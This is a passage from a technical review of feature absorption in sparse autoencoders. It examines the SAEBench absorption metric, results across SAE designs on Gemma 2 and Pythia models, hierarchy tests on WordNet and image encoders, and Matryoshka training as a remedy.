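The difference could be large. In the earlier example with an absorption rate of 6%, the main latents did not activate on 300 of the 1,000 words that the S probe classified correctly. Under the published settings, nearly all 300 words would score 1, because each word activates dozens of latents and at least one almost certainly has a positive overlap with the probe. The absorption score would be about 0.30 even if the other 700 words scored 0.

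Chance overlap between directions can also raise the score, even when the main latent works properly. The cosine between two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.021. If negative overlaps count as zero, the average is about 0.008. Sixty unrelated latents, each as active as the main latent, would then contribute about 0.50 times the main latent's activation. A main latent with a cosine of 0.6 to the probe, about the same as latent 6510's, would contribute 0.60 times its activation. The score would be $0.50/1.10$, or about 0.45, without any absorption.

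In the real reconstruction, negative overlaps would cancel most of that 0.50, but the formula drops them. The second condition would exclude roughly half of such inputs, those whose overlaps sum to less than zero, which still leaves an average above 0.2. Real latents are not random directions and don't all fire equally strongly, so these figures only show that the effect could be large.

Later papers use stricter settings. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes an SAE whose latents can take negative values, reports running the benchmark with a minimum cosine of 0.025 and a minimum share of 0.4. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* allows at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1, and attributes this rule to the benchmark.

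| Source | Minimum cosine with probe | Minimum share of the letter's direction | Most latents that can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | none | 0 | all |
| *AbsTopK* | 0.025 | 0.4 | not stated |
| *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* | 0.1 | not stated | 3 |

A cosine of 0.1 is nearly five standard deviations from zero for a random direction, so requiring at least that much removes almost all accidental overlap. It would also exclude some real absorption, since Chanin and colleagues found that most absorbing latents had cosines between 0.05 and 0.15. A minimum share of 0.4 avoids this cosine cutoff but misses partial absorption in which the other latents supply less than 40%.

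It is unclear which settings produced the scores plotted in SAEBench. If the software's defaults differ from the published settings, the plotted scores may be much less inflated than the calculations above suggest. Either way, scores that two papers both report as "the SAEBench absorption score" may not measure the same quantity.

The score also assumes that the SAE has a letter latent. A sparse probe always returns a best latent, even if that latent barely tracks the letter, and whatever the other latents contribute then counts as absorption. *Tree SAE* guards against this by counting a latent as a letter latent only if its F1 score is above 0.4.

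### Results across architectures, widths and sparsity levels

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle of two models, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of EleutherAI's Pythia-160M. They used seven designs: ReLU; TopK; BatchTopK; JumpReLU; Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly; P-annealing, which shifts the sparsity penalty during training from the sum of activations towards a count of active latents; and Matryoshka BatchTopK, a version of the nested design mentioned earlier. For each design they trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, aiming for six L0 values from 20 to 640 and obtaining values from 20 to about 1,000. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

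SAEBench plots 1 minus the absorption score, so that higher is better on every chart. The results below are in terms of absorption itself.

On Gemma 2 2B, absorption fell as L0 rose, as in the earlier results from the ablation test. Accidental overlap would instead raise the score as L0 rises. In the example above, overlap alone would give a score of about 0.22 with 20 unrelated latents and 0.73 with 200. So the fall in absorption is probably real, unless the main latents fire much more strongly relative to the others in denser SAEs.

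Absorption increased with width for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. This comparison averages over L0 values between 40 and 200, and the designs have different spreads of L0 within that range, so it is better evidence about width than about which design is best. Karvonen and colleagues also scored the Gemma Scope SAEs, with widths from 16,000 to a million latents, on three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Absorption was worse in wider SAEs in both models. This adds substantially to the evidence for the earlier trend with width, which relied on two widths of a single model. The layers include layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, where the ablation test cannot be used.

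The SAEs all trained for the same number of steps, so a latent in a wide SAE probably had fewer examples to learn from than one in a narrow SAE. This complicates the width result a little. Longer training might change the slope, and could increase absorption if the absorbed solution is the better optimum.

The designs rank differently on absorption and on reconstruction. The middle column below gives their ranking at L0 below 100 on loss recovered, which measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation.

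| Design | Rank on loss recovered, L0 below 100 | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 1 | less than ReLU |
| TopK | 2 | less than ReLU |
| JumpReLU | 3 | less than ReLU |
| Gated | 4 | less than ReLU, more than P-annealing |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 5 | least |
| P-annealing | 6 | less than Gated |
| ReLU | 7 | most |

Better reconstruction doesn't imply less absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have the least absorption but rank fifth on reconstruction, and P-annealing SAEs have less absorption than Gated SAEs but worse reconstruction. The two-feature proof gives a reason to expect this, because absorption makes the code sparser without changing the reconstruction. There is no simple tradeoff either, since ReLU SAEs are worst on both.

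ReLU's result is consistent with the calculation that an L1 penalty rewards absorption at any sparsity level, whereas a TopK limit rewards it only when $k$ is too small. Shrinkage, a less interesting cause, may also contribute. An L1 penalty shrinks every activation, so the main latents of a ReLU SAE nearly always contribute less than the full letter direction. The second condition then excludes few inputs, and more of the accidental overlap enters the average.

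Karvonen and colleagues report a 30% to 40% advantage for hierarchical designs on absorption and one other metric. The Matryoshka advantage is clearest at L0 values of 40 to 200 and often disappears above 200. They report that no combination of width and sparsity in the earlier designs did well on every metric, partly because absorption worsened with width. They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, since denser SAEs are harder to interpret.

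These comparisons may be noisy. They cover 252 combinations of seven designs, three widths, six L0 targets and two models, which suggests that the researchers trained each one only once. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested how much other SAEBench metrics vary between training runs. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each, and the differences between variants were clearly larger than the noise on only seven of 34 metrics. On several metrics, a different variant scored best for each seed.

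Chanin left absorption out of the audit because it diagnoses one specific failure and isn't a general measure of quality. The absorption score therefore has no comparable noise estimate, and the audit did not check it against synthetic data with known features, although the synthetic benchmark he used contains thousands of parent-child pairs. A gap of 30% or more that persists over several L0 values is unlikely to come from variation between random seeds. Smaller gaps are less reliable, including the one between Gated and P-annealing, though Karvonen and colleagues call that gap consistent.

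*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares absorption results for 246 of the SAEBench SAEs with proxies for how redundant the latents are and how well a language model can describe them. The rank correlation is 0.248, which is statistically significant with so many SAEs but accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ranks. General quality measures are therefore a poor substitute for measuring absorption directly. But the comparison pools Gemma and Pythia SAEs, which may have weakened the correlation.

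Absorption and the other metrics that depend on labelled concepts showed substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M than on Gemma 2 2B, while reconstruction trends were the same. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents concepts such as spelling more weakly, and they base their main conclusions on Gemma. Accidental overlap may also have a larger effect on Pythia-160M, because its activations have only 768 dimensions. Random directions in that space have cosines about 1.7 times as large as in Gemma 2 2B, so every unrelated latent contributes more to $A$.

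The Pythia results show that a ranking of SAE designs on one model may not hold on another. They also show that the absorption score needs a model that represents the labelled concept well, which is why the researchers did not apply it to a randomly initialised model. The results do not establish whether small models have more or less absorption than larger ones.

### Two scores that disagree on a compressed model

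Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used the benchmark to test whether an SAE still works after the language model it was trained on is compressed. They removed half of the weights in Gemma 2 2B's attention and MLP layers, keeping those with the largest product of weight and typical input. They then compared four SAEs on layer 12 of the compressed model: the original Gemma Scope SAE, two copies of it, one with 25% of its weights removed and one with 50%, and a new SAE trained on the compressed model.

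The benchmark scores use two absorption measures, both averaged over letters. The absorption fraction includes partial absorption, while full absorption counts only cases where other latents have completely replaced the expected ones.

| Activations and measure | Original SAE | 25% of weights removed | 50% of weights removed | New SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, absorption fraction | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.111 | 0.355 |
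| Residual stream, full absorption | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.001 |
| MLP output, absorption fraction | 0.345 | 0.238 | 0.208 | 0.409 |
| MLP output, full absorption | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.001 |

On the residual stream, the new SAE has more than three times as much absorption as the original by one measure and about a hundredth as much by the other. The standard deviation of the new SAE's fraction across the 26 letters is 0.229, so the standard error of its mean is about 0.045. Variation between letters can't explain a gap of 0.25.

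One possible reason is that the new SAE spreads each letter over more latents, averaging 2.4 main latents per letter on the residual stream against 1.2 for the original. If the main latents almost always fire but many others contribute a little, the absorption fraction will be high and full absorption close to zero. A denser SAE would behave this way, but confirming this explanation would require comparing the two SAEs' L0 values on the same tokens.

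For the original SAE on the residual stream, the two measures nearly agree (0.106 and 0.102), which suggests that most of its absorption is complete. On the MLP output, the absorption fraction is eight times the full-absorption score, so most absorption there is partial or shared.

Gupte and colleagues conclude that the pruned copies have absorption scores comparable to the new SAE's, but this is hard to reconcile with the table, at least for the residual stream. Their chart's caption describes higher absorption scores as better, whereas their appendix defines higher scores as more absorption. The caption would be right for SAEBench's plots, which show 1 minus the score, but the numbers in the table fit the appendix. Under the appendix's definition, the pruned copies have less partial absorption than the new SAE but more full absorption. Whether the pruned copies or the new SAE is preferable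 depends on whether weak activations are good enough for the intended use.

### Is the probe a fair reference?

The absorption score treats the probe direction as the feature's true direction. With ablation, an error in the probe could select the wrong latents for testing, but a latent still had to change the model's answer. Without ablation, the score has no check for probe errors.

A small error in the probe's direction can create apparent absorption. If an SAE has correct, separate latents for a parent $f_1$ and its child $f_2$, but the probe points along $f_1 + 0.2 f_2$, the probe's cosine with the true direction is 0.98, so it would probably classify almost perfectly. On an input with both features, the parent's latent contributes 1 and the child's latent 0.2 (up to a common scale), so the score is $0.2/1.2 = 0.17$. A cosine filter of 0.1 doesn't remove this case because the child's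 latent has a cosine of 0.20 with the probe. Requiring a share of at least 0.4 would remove it.

A probe error in the opposite direction hides absorption. If the probe points along $f_1 - 0.2 f_2$ and the child's latent has absorbed a fifth of the parent, the latent's contributions along $f_1$ and $f_2$ cancel and the score is 0.

Logistic regression can learn such a mixture because it only has to separate one letter's words from the others. For example, if words with that letter are capitalised more often in the training data, the probe can gain accuracy by adding some of the direction for capitals. A letter may also correspond to several features. Chanin suggests in his audit that a model might represent "is the letter L" as "is capital L or is lowercase L", in which case a probe for L would point between the two. The splitting rule handles this if both latents raise F1 by 0.03, but if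 one group is small, the score counts its latent as absorbing.

The probe can be fair even when the parent feature $f_1$ and the child feature $f_2$ are not orthogonal. A perfect classifier for the parent uses a direction orthogonal to $f_2$, so a correct child latent contributes nothing to the score. But when there are more features than dimensions, a real probe cannot be orthogonal to every other feature.

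Karvonen and colleagues partly address the problem by scoring only tokens that the probe gets right, reasoning that it would be unfair to expect the main latents to find a letter the probe misses. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* goes further and leaves out letters whose probe has an F1 score of 0.6 or below. Both rules limit the effect of weak probes, but a probe that classifies well can still have a mixed direction, as the example with a cosine of 0.98 shows.

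Using the same probe for all SAEs doesn't make its errors cancel when researchers compare SAEs of different widths. In the example, a narrow SAE with no child latent scores 0 because no other latent contributes anything, while a wider SAE that correctly adds a child latent scores 0.17. A mixed probe could therefore make absorption appear to grow with width.

The ablation results are the best evidence that a mixed probe doesn't fully explain the higher absorption in wider SAEs. Chanin and colleagues also found this pattern with the ablation test, and a mixed probe alone could not have produced it there. Their ablations on "short" also showed that the model's answer for that word depended on the probe direction.

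Dvořák offers evidence against relying on the probe alone. He reports that the standard metric appears to overstate absorption for a property that has a distributed representation in the model and no measurable causal effect. His controls ruled out simpler explanations, but he describes the overstatement as small and notes that the result depends on one property with enough data.

The metric and ablation may disagree because the projection score counts ordinary overlap as absorption, as the calculations with random directions suggest it can. Alternatively, ablation may miss absorption shared among many latents, because its rule requires a single latent to lead by a clear margin. Both errors are most likely on distributed properties, so a disagreement there doesn't show which test is wrong. If the model uses the property in its answer, ablating all the supposed absorbing latents together,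 then again while leaving the probe direction intact, would distinguish the two explanations. For a property the model does not use, neither ablation would change anything, and the score would depend entirely on the probe.

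## Evidence from other hierarchies and from tests without labels

Papers on absorption tend to illustrate it with a country or a colour but measure it on spelling. Gupte and colleagues use India and Asia as their example. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which proposes an SAE that varies the number of active latents with input complexity, uses red and colour. Both report SAEBench's first-letter score. Peng and colleagues tested geography and species, but they measured whether some latent recovers each concept, not whether another latent fires in its place on some inputs. There seem to be no published absorption measurements for programming code, topics or biological models.

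### Capital letters and word lists

Capitalisation was the only property besides spelling for which Dvořák had enough cases in Gemma 2, and his ablation test found no absorption there. One signal, 0.12 on 130 cases, was only slightly above chance. He notes that a single property can't show whether absorption depends on the type of property.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* tests hierarchies based on word meaning. It looks for 16 lists of English words, such as weekdays and months, in 36 SAEs trained on Gemma, and assigns each concept the least active latent that still covers at least 70% of its words. If the SAE preserves the hierarchy, the latent for weekdays should fire mostly on inputs where the latent for a broader group, such as time, also fires. This did not happen in 60% of the pairs, compared with 13% when a random subset of the group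 replaced the list.

A time latent that does not fire on weekdays would produce this result, but so would a weekday latent that also fires on unrelated words. The researchers found something like the second case in spelling. Their letter latents respond to a letter near the start of a token, not only to the first letter, so the latent for W, which is smaller than the one for T, responds to the prefix "tw". This overlap involves no absorption, so the 60% is not an absorption rate.

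The same experiments raise the question of whether absorbing latents represent child features at all. On the first-letter task, the researchers found 7,067 absorbing latents, none of which fired mostly on tokens where the letter's main latent also fired. This is nearly automatic, because an absorbing latent by definition fires where the main latent does not, and the India latent in the learned pair would fail the same test. A more informative result is that about half the tokens on which the absorbing latents fire do not start with the letter.

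In one TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the main latent for S misses 682 test tokens that start with S. Other latents absorb 486 of them, and latent 2108 alone absorbs 306. Latent 2108 fires on 4,379 tokens, of which only 56% start with S. The rest contain "st" elsewhere, as in "isStatic" and "RestController". The latent seems to represent the letter sequence "st", which overlaps with "starts with S" but is not a special case of it.

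In the toy models, absorption weakened when the child occurred without the parent even 5% of the time. Here the supposed child occurs without the parent 44% of the time, yet the main latent doesn't fire at all on "stasis" and "stereotyp". The fixed limit of $k$ active latents may explain this, since turning off the main latent makes room for another. It is also possible that the model's own feature is "S near the start", in which case "isStatic" contains the parent too and the hierarchy is stricter than the spelling labels suggest.

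### Hierarchies built from latents that fire together

Working without labels, Grandien and colleagues trained six types of SAE on activations from three image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and the one in Gemma 4 E2B), using a large collection of captioned web images. They measured how often one latent fires when another does, and linked pairs with a high conditional probability as parent and child. They used 500,000 images to build each hierarchy and another 500,000 to evaluate it.

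About a third of the latents in a TopK SAE trained on CLIP had a place in such a hierarchy. The hierarchies often made sense. In one from a Matryoshka SAE, a latent for birds was above one for chickens, which was above latents for roosters, hens and eggs. A latent for angels was also under the one for birds, probably because angels have wings.

They then compared the strengths of the parent's and children's latents. The parent's latent should usually fire at least as strongly as the child's, and the two should rise and fall together. TopK SAEs scored low on both measures. Matryoshka SAEs had less all-or-nothing absorption, but the parent's latent still tended to be weaker when the child's was strong. The trends were similar across the three encoders, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the problem to how SAEs are trained rather than to the activations.

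This is the best evidence for absorption outside language, but it cannot show how common silent gaps are. The method links two latents only if the parent's latent usually fires when the child's does. Under full absorption the two never fire together, so the method leaves the pair out of the hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues therefore measured partial absorption only among pairs that were not fully absorbed.

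The strength measurements are also ambiguous. Suppose an input contains $a$ of the parent feature and $b$ of the child. In the two-feature model, the parent's latent fires at $a - \delta b$ and the child's at $b$. If $a$ and $b$ vary independently, the correlation between the latents is zero without absorption and negative with it. If $a$ and $b$ rise together, absorption only reduces a positive correlation. A low positive correlation could therefore mean that there is some absorption, or that there is none and the strengths are weakly related. Grandien and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with a model that can be more certain that a picture shows an egg than that the egg is a chicken's.

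Latents that fire together can also be unrelated in meaning. *Tree SAE* found a latent for times of day and days of the week whose apparent child fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* measured how common such false parent-child pairs are. For pairs in which one latent fired mostly on tokens where the other also fired, a language model wrote a rule describing each latent, and the researchers tested the rules on new tokens. A pair passed if the broad latent's rule matched the narrow latent's tokens and the narrow latent's rule did not match the broad latent's other tokens.

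| Share of tokens on which the broader latent fires | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| under 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1% to 10% | 37 | 32% |
| over 10% | 37 | 3% |

The latents for Reuters and CNN, for instance, lay inside a latent for news media. But 87% of the narrower latents lay inside one that fired on more than 10% of tokens, and containment in such a broad latent is almost no evidence that two latents are related in meaning. A search for absorption that starts from such pairs would need to discard the very broad latents first.

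### WordNet families and another meaning of absorption

Zhang and colleagues tested a theory of absorption on WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. *HiPACE* uses "absorption" in the other sense noted earlier, where a family such as fruit collapses into one shared direction.

Their theory begins with a simple model of a family. The parent has a unit direction $v$, and each of its $K$ children has the direction

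$$u_i = v + \alpha r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is a unit vector at right angles to $v$ and to the other children's $r$ vectors, and $\alpha$ sets how much each child differs from the family. Each child is present independently with probability $p$. When $k$ of them are present, the activation is

$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i$$

where $S$ is the set of children present. The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent. A dictionary with one latent per child reconstructs $x$ perfectly and costs $\lambda k$. A dictionary with a single latent for $v$ costs only $\lambda$ in sparsity, but it loses everything specific to the children, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared latent is at least as cheap when

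$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the threshold is 0.50 with two children present and 0.33 with four. The table shows the losses at $\lambda = 0.4$.

| Children present ($k$) | Cost with one latent per child | Cost with one shared latent | Threshold $\lambda_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.65 | none |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 0.33 |

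When only one child is present, a shared latent doesn't reduce the sparsity penalty, so training doesn't favor it however strong the penalty is. The usual cases of absorption have only one child present, such as a token that is a single word or a text about one country.

In the dictionary with one latent per child, each child's latent writes $v$ along with its own part, and no latent represents fruit by itself. This is full absorption in the usual sense, where the children have taken over every case of the parent. The threshold is therefore the penalty at which one kind of absorption replaces the other, and a result about what happens above it provides little evidence about the "Asia except India" case. Because fruit never occurs without one of its children in this model, the comparison never includes a fruit latent that fires on some fruit inputs and not on others.

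Zhang and colleagues also consider a mixed dictionary, with a latent for $v$ and latents for some of the $r_i$. At any given penalty, at least one of the pure dictionaries does as well or better. If training fixes one latent on $v$, as they suggest a Matryoshka SAE might, then also activating a child's latent lowers the total loss only when $\lambda$ is below $\alpha^2$, here 0.25, however many children are present.

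To check the formula, they simulated 30 combinations of $K$ and $\alpha^2$, with 20,000 inputs each. They computed both losses on every input and recorded the penalty at which the shared latent gave the lower loss on at least half of the inputs with two or more children. The formula, using the most common value of $k$, was within 5.3% of this penalty in all 30 combinations. The simulation didn't involve an SAE, so it confirms only that one typical value of $k$ can represent the whole distribution. The trained SAEs described earlier, which matched in 12 of 16 settings, are a harder test.

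For a real language model, they registered a test in advance, using public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M and 50 WordNet families with 4 to 10 children each. For each family, they found the latent that was most often the strongest on the children's inputs and calculated the share of those inputs on which it was strongest. They predicted that families with a higher estimated threshold would have a lower share. A correlation between threshold and share of $-0.6$ or below would count as a success, and anything above $-0.3$ as a failure.

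The correlation was $+0.41$. Replications on the MLP activations of Pythia-160M and the larger Pythia-410M gave $+0.12$ and $+0.49$. Zhang and colleagues attributed the wrong sign mainly to family size, because a single latent will, by chance, rank first on a larger share of a small family. When they subtracted this chance baseline, the correlations fell to near zero, which still did not support the theory.

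They disclosed the failure and developed a new measure on the same 50 families:

$$\mathrm{gap} = s_{\text{parent}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} s_{\text{child},j}$$

Each $s$ measures how similar a direction calculated from the model's activations is to the SAE's decoder directions. For the parent's direction, the tests used the family's average activation at layer 6 and the direction along which the family varies most at layer 11. The whole procedure was then fixed before new families were scored. The theory predicts a negative correlation between the gap and the estimated threshold.

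| Families | Layer | Number of families | Correlation, controlling for family size | p-value against shuffled siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to develop the measure | 6 | 50 | −0.681 | 0.005 |
| Used to develop the measure | 11 | 50 | −0.933 | 0.005 |
| Held out | 6 | 75 | −0.605 | 0.002 |
| Held out | 11 | 41 | −0.914 | 0.002 |

The shuffled-sibling control replaced each family's children with children from other families, 500 times for the held-out sets. No shuffle gave a correlation as strong as the real one, so the p-value was 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles can produce. The correlations on new families are good evidence that the decoder directions reflect real families of words. However, the result depends on the choice of direction. At layer 11, the average activation gave a correlation that was not significantly stronger than those from shuffled families ($p = 0.108$).

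The evidence for the threshold is weaker. Zhang and colleagues estimated it as $\alpha^2 K/(K-1)$, using the family size $K$ in place of $k$, the number of children present. Their correlation controls for $K$, so most of the remaining variation is in $\alpha^2$. The test therefore shows that the decoder depends on how much a family's members differ, but it doesn't test the dependence on $k$, which is the distinctive part of the theory. They also added a family's parent or child direction to the model's activations at layer 6. The two directions raised the parent category's score by the same median amount (0.0523), so this intervention cannot distinguish them.

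None of these results measures silent gaps, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They distinguish whether the dictionary contains a direction for the parent, whether a child's latent fires on a given input, and whether a latent skips part of its concept. Their theorem addresses only the first question. The only test based on which latents fire on WordNet words was the one that failed, and it recorded which latent was strongest, not whether a parent's latent was silent.

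### What absorption leaves in the weights

Absorption might be detectable without any inputs, because it leaves a pattern in the SAE's weights. The parent's encoder direction points away from the child, and the child's decoder direction contains the parent. *A is for Absorption* suggests looking for this asymmetry but warns that it may have other causes. Nobody seems to have published a hit rate for such a detector on language model SAEs.

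Based on the two-feature proof, the detector would look for two latents whose decoder directions have a positive cosine and whose encoder directions have a negative cosine of the same magnitude. The last row below is a case without absorption, in which the model's own parent and child directions overlap and the SAE has learned both correctly.

| Case | Cosine between the two decoder directions | Cosine between the two encoder directions | Cosine between the parent latent's encoder and decoder |
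|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents, features at right angles | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Full absorption, child as strong as parent | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Full absorption, child 8 times as strong | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.99 |
| Correct latents, features with a cosine of 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

The second and fourth rows are identical. When features overlap, a latent that responds only to the parent must have an encoder direction at right angles to the child, so its encoder tilts away from its decoder direction. The weights alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the SAE has merged Asia into its India latent or the model's India direction already points partly towards Asia. Telling these apart requires a label, or an ablation that tests how the model uses the shared part.

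*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) analyses how an SAE adapts to overlapping features. Separate encoder weights let the SAE reduce leakage from one feature into another's latent without changing the decoder. It can also compensate by adjusting a latent's bias or the length of its encoder direction, so the size of the encoder-decoder asymmetry need not match that of the overlap.

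A latent's encoder and decoder directions normally differ somewhat. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compared them in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. The average cosine was about 0.8, and about 0.55 in early layers. It was much lower in a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. One absorbed word like the one in the third row would reduce the main latent's cosine only from 1.00 to 0.99, which would be impossible to notice among differences this large.

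Many absorbed words would have a larger effect. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found about 79 absorbing latents per letter in a TopK SAE with 65,000 latents. If each were like the third row, with all the children at right angles, the main latent's cosine would fall to about 0.67, which is still within the range of the averages above.

A high cosine doesn't rule out absorption either. Zhang and colleagues report a median cosine of 0.94 for the latents that were most often the strongest in each of their 50 families. On the same assumptions, that value would allow for about eight absorbed words. They take it as evidence against hedging, but hedging as Chanin and colleagues define it changes both directions in the same way, so the cosine would stay high.

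In TopK SAEs, a latent can also be inactive when its value before the TopK step is positive, because other latents have larger values. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examined tokens on which a more specific latent fired and its broader parent latent did not. With $k = 20$, the parent's value before the TopK step was positive on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. The encoder directions of parent and child were also nearly orthogonal, which would rule out the second row of the table but not the third, where the expected cosine is only −0.12.

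### Comparing two SAEs

The LessWrong post *looking for feature absorption automatically* proposes a method that uses ablation instead of weights and needs a second SAE trained on the same activations. Suppose the first SAE's India latent has absorbed the Asia feature, while the second SAE represents the two concepts in separate latents. Ablating the first SAE's Asia latent on a text about Japan changes the second SAE's Asia latent. Ablating the first SAE's India latent on a text about India changes both the India and Asia latents in the second SAE. The method searches for pairs like this, in which one latent affects everything the other does and something else. It scores the overlap by the cosine similarity between the two lists of effects.

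The post acknowledges that this fails if both SAEs have the same absorption. The second SAE's Asia latent would then not fire on texts about India, and ablating the first SAE's India latent could not change that. Two SAEs may differ enough, because training is sensitive to the random seed, and the letters with the most absorption did vary between the Gemma Scope SAEs. But the strictest hierarchies are the most likely to be absorbed in both. A denser second SAE should help, since absorption falls as L0 rises.

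Even a clear match would show only that the two SAEs divide the same activation differently. If the model has an India direction that contains part of Asia, the first SAE represents it correctly and the second has split one feature into two.

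## Training experiments that try to reduce absorption

An ordinary SAE's training loss falls when a child's latent absorbs the parent's direction, because the reconstruction stays the same and fewer latents are active. To prevent absorption, a training method has to penalize this change. The most widely tested method does so by requiring small parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own.

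### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train a dictionary as a series of nested SAEs, like Russian dolls. The first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct the input on their own, then the first $m_2$ latents, and so on up to the whole dictionary. With $\hat{x}_m$ for the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss is

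$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is a standard extra term that keeps latents from going permanently silent.

Suppose that the Asia latent is in the inner level and the India latent is only in the full dictionary. On a text about India, the activation is $f_1 + f_2$, and the two solutions from the two-feature proof have these errors:

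| Solution | Asia latent | India latent | Inner reconstruction | Inner error | Full error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents ($\delta = 0$) | 1 | 1 | $f_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Full absorption ($\delta = 1$) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The loss of an ordinary SAE includes only the last column. The two solutions have equal values there, so the sparsity penalty makes absorption the lower-loss solution. In a Matryoshka SAE, absorption doubles the inner error, because the inner level has no India latent to supply the missing Asia direction.

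For partial absorption the inner error is $1 + \delta^2$. If each level also has an L1 penalty, the part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ is

$$p_{11}(\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta)$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the Asia latent keeps 90% of its activation on texts about India, whereas in an ordinary SAE the best solution turns it off completely. So nesting makes absorption small in this example, but not zero.

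The SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B have no L1 penalty and use BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active. Turning off the Asia latent lets another latent be active instead, which is useful if the limit is tight. But it adds an error of 1 at every level that contains the Asia latent and not the India latent. An SAE with five levels can have four such levels, and if the other latent is in the outermost level, it reduces the error only at that level.

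This protection works only between levels. If the Asia and India latents are in the same level, every partial reconstruction contains both or neither, and the incentive for absorption is the same as in an ordinary SAE. In the sparsest four-level Matryoshka SAE that *Tree SAE* trained on GPT-2 small, about 21 of the 32 latents active on a typical token came from the first level, which held 1,536 of the 24,576 latents, so many latents that fire together share a level. A level that small probably has few latents for single words such as "short", but it could easily hold latents for both a continent and a common country.

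Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing new level sizes at random for each batch, so that a boundary sometimes falls between any two given latents. They preferred fixed sizes for Gemma because these scored slightly better on their evaluations.

One toy model has a tree of features in which a child occurs only with its parent. In an ordinary SAE, the parent's latent did not fire when its child's latent did. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent's latent stayed active, and the decoder directions matched the true features with only slight overlap. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because according to the training details, only the Matryoshka SAE's L0 was steered towards the true average number of active features, 1.23. Absorption pushes L0 below that number, so this adjustment discourages absorption by itself. Nobody knows the true number for a language model.

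A second experiment used a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity also had latents for Lily and Sue, but its latent for female names still fired on both. This is one concept, chosen as an illustration, but it shows that Matryoshka training can reduce absorption outside spelling.

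The main test of the Matryoshka SAE used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 65,536 latents, with levels ending at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The training data and settings matched those of the SAEBench baselines. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. These rates come from SAEBench's evaluation on the first-letter task, so they are probably not comparable with the rates of a few per cent from the ablation test. Matryoshka SAEs also ranked first on absorption in SAEBench's own comparison.

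The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations slightly less well than BatchTopK, explaining 70% of the variance against 72%. Bussmann and colleagues expected some loss, since absorption is an efficient way to stay within a sparsity budget. At higher L0 values, the language model predicted text about equally well from either SAE's reconstruction. Training the Matryoshka SAE with five levels took about 50% longer.

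### Hedging in the inner levels

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Each inner level is a narrow SAE, so it may have an Asia latent but no India latent. It can then reduce its error by mixing some of the India direction into the Asia latent.

The size of the mixture is easy to calculate if the parent's latent fires at 1 whenever the parent is present and the sparsity penalty is left out. Let the parent's decoder direction be $f_1 + \eta f_2$, and let $q$ be the share of the parent's inputs that also contain the child. The inner error is $\eta^2$ when the parent is alone and $(1-\eta)^2$ when the child is present too. In the full dictionary, the child's latent supplies the missing $1 - \eta$, but no latent can remove the surplus $\eta$ when the parent is alone. If the inner level's loss has weight $\beta$ and the full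 dictionary's has weight 1, the best mixture is

$$\eta^* = \frac{\beta q}{\beta + 1 - q}$$

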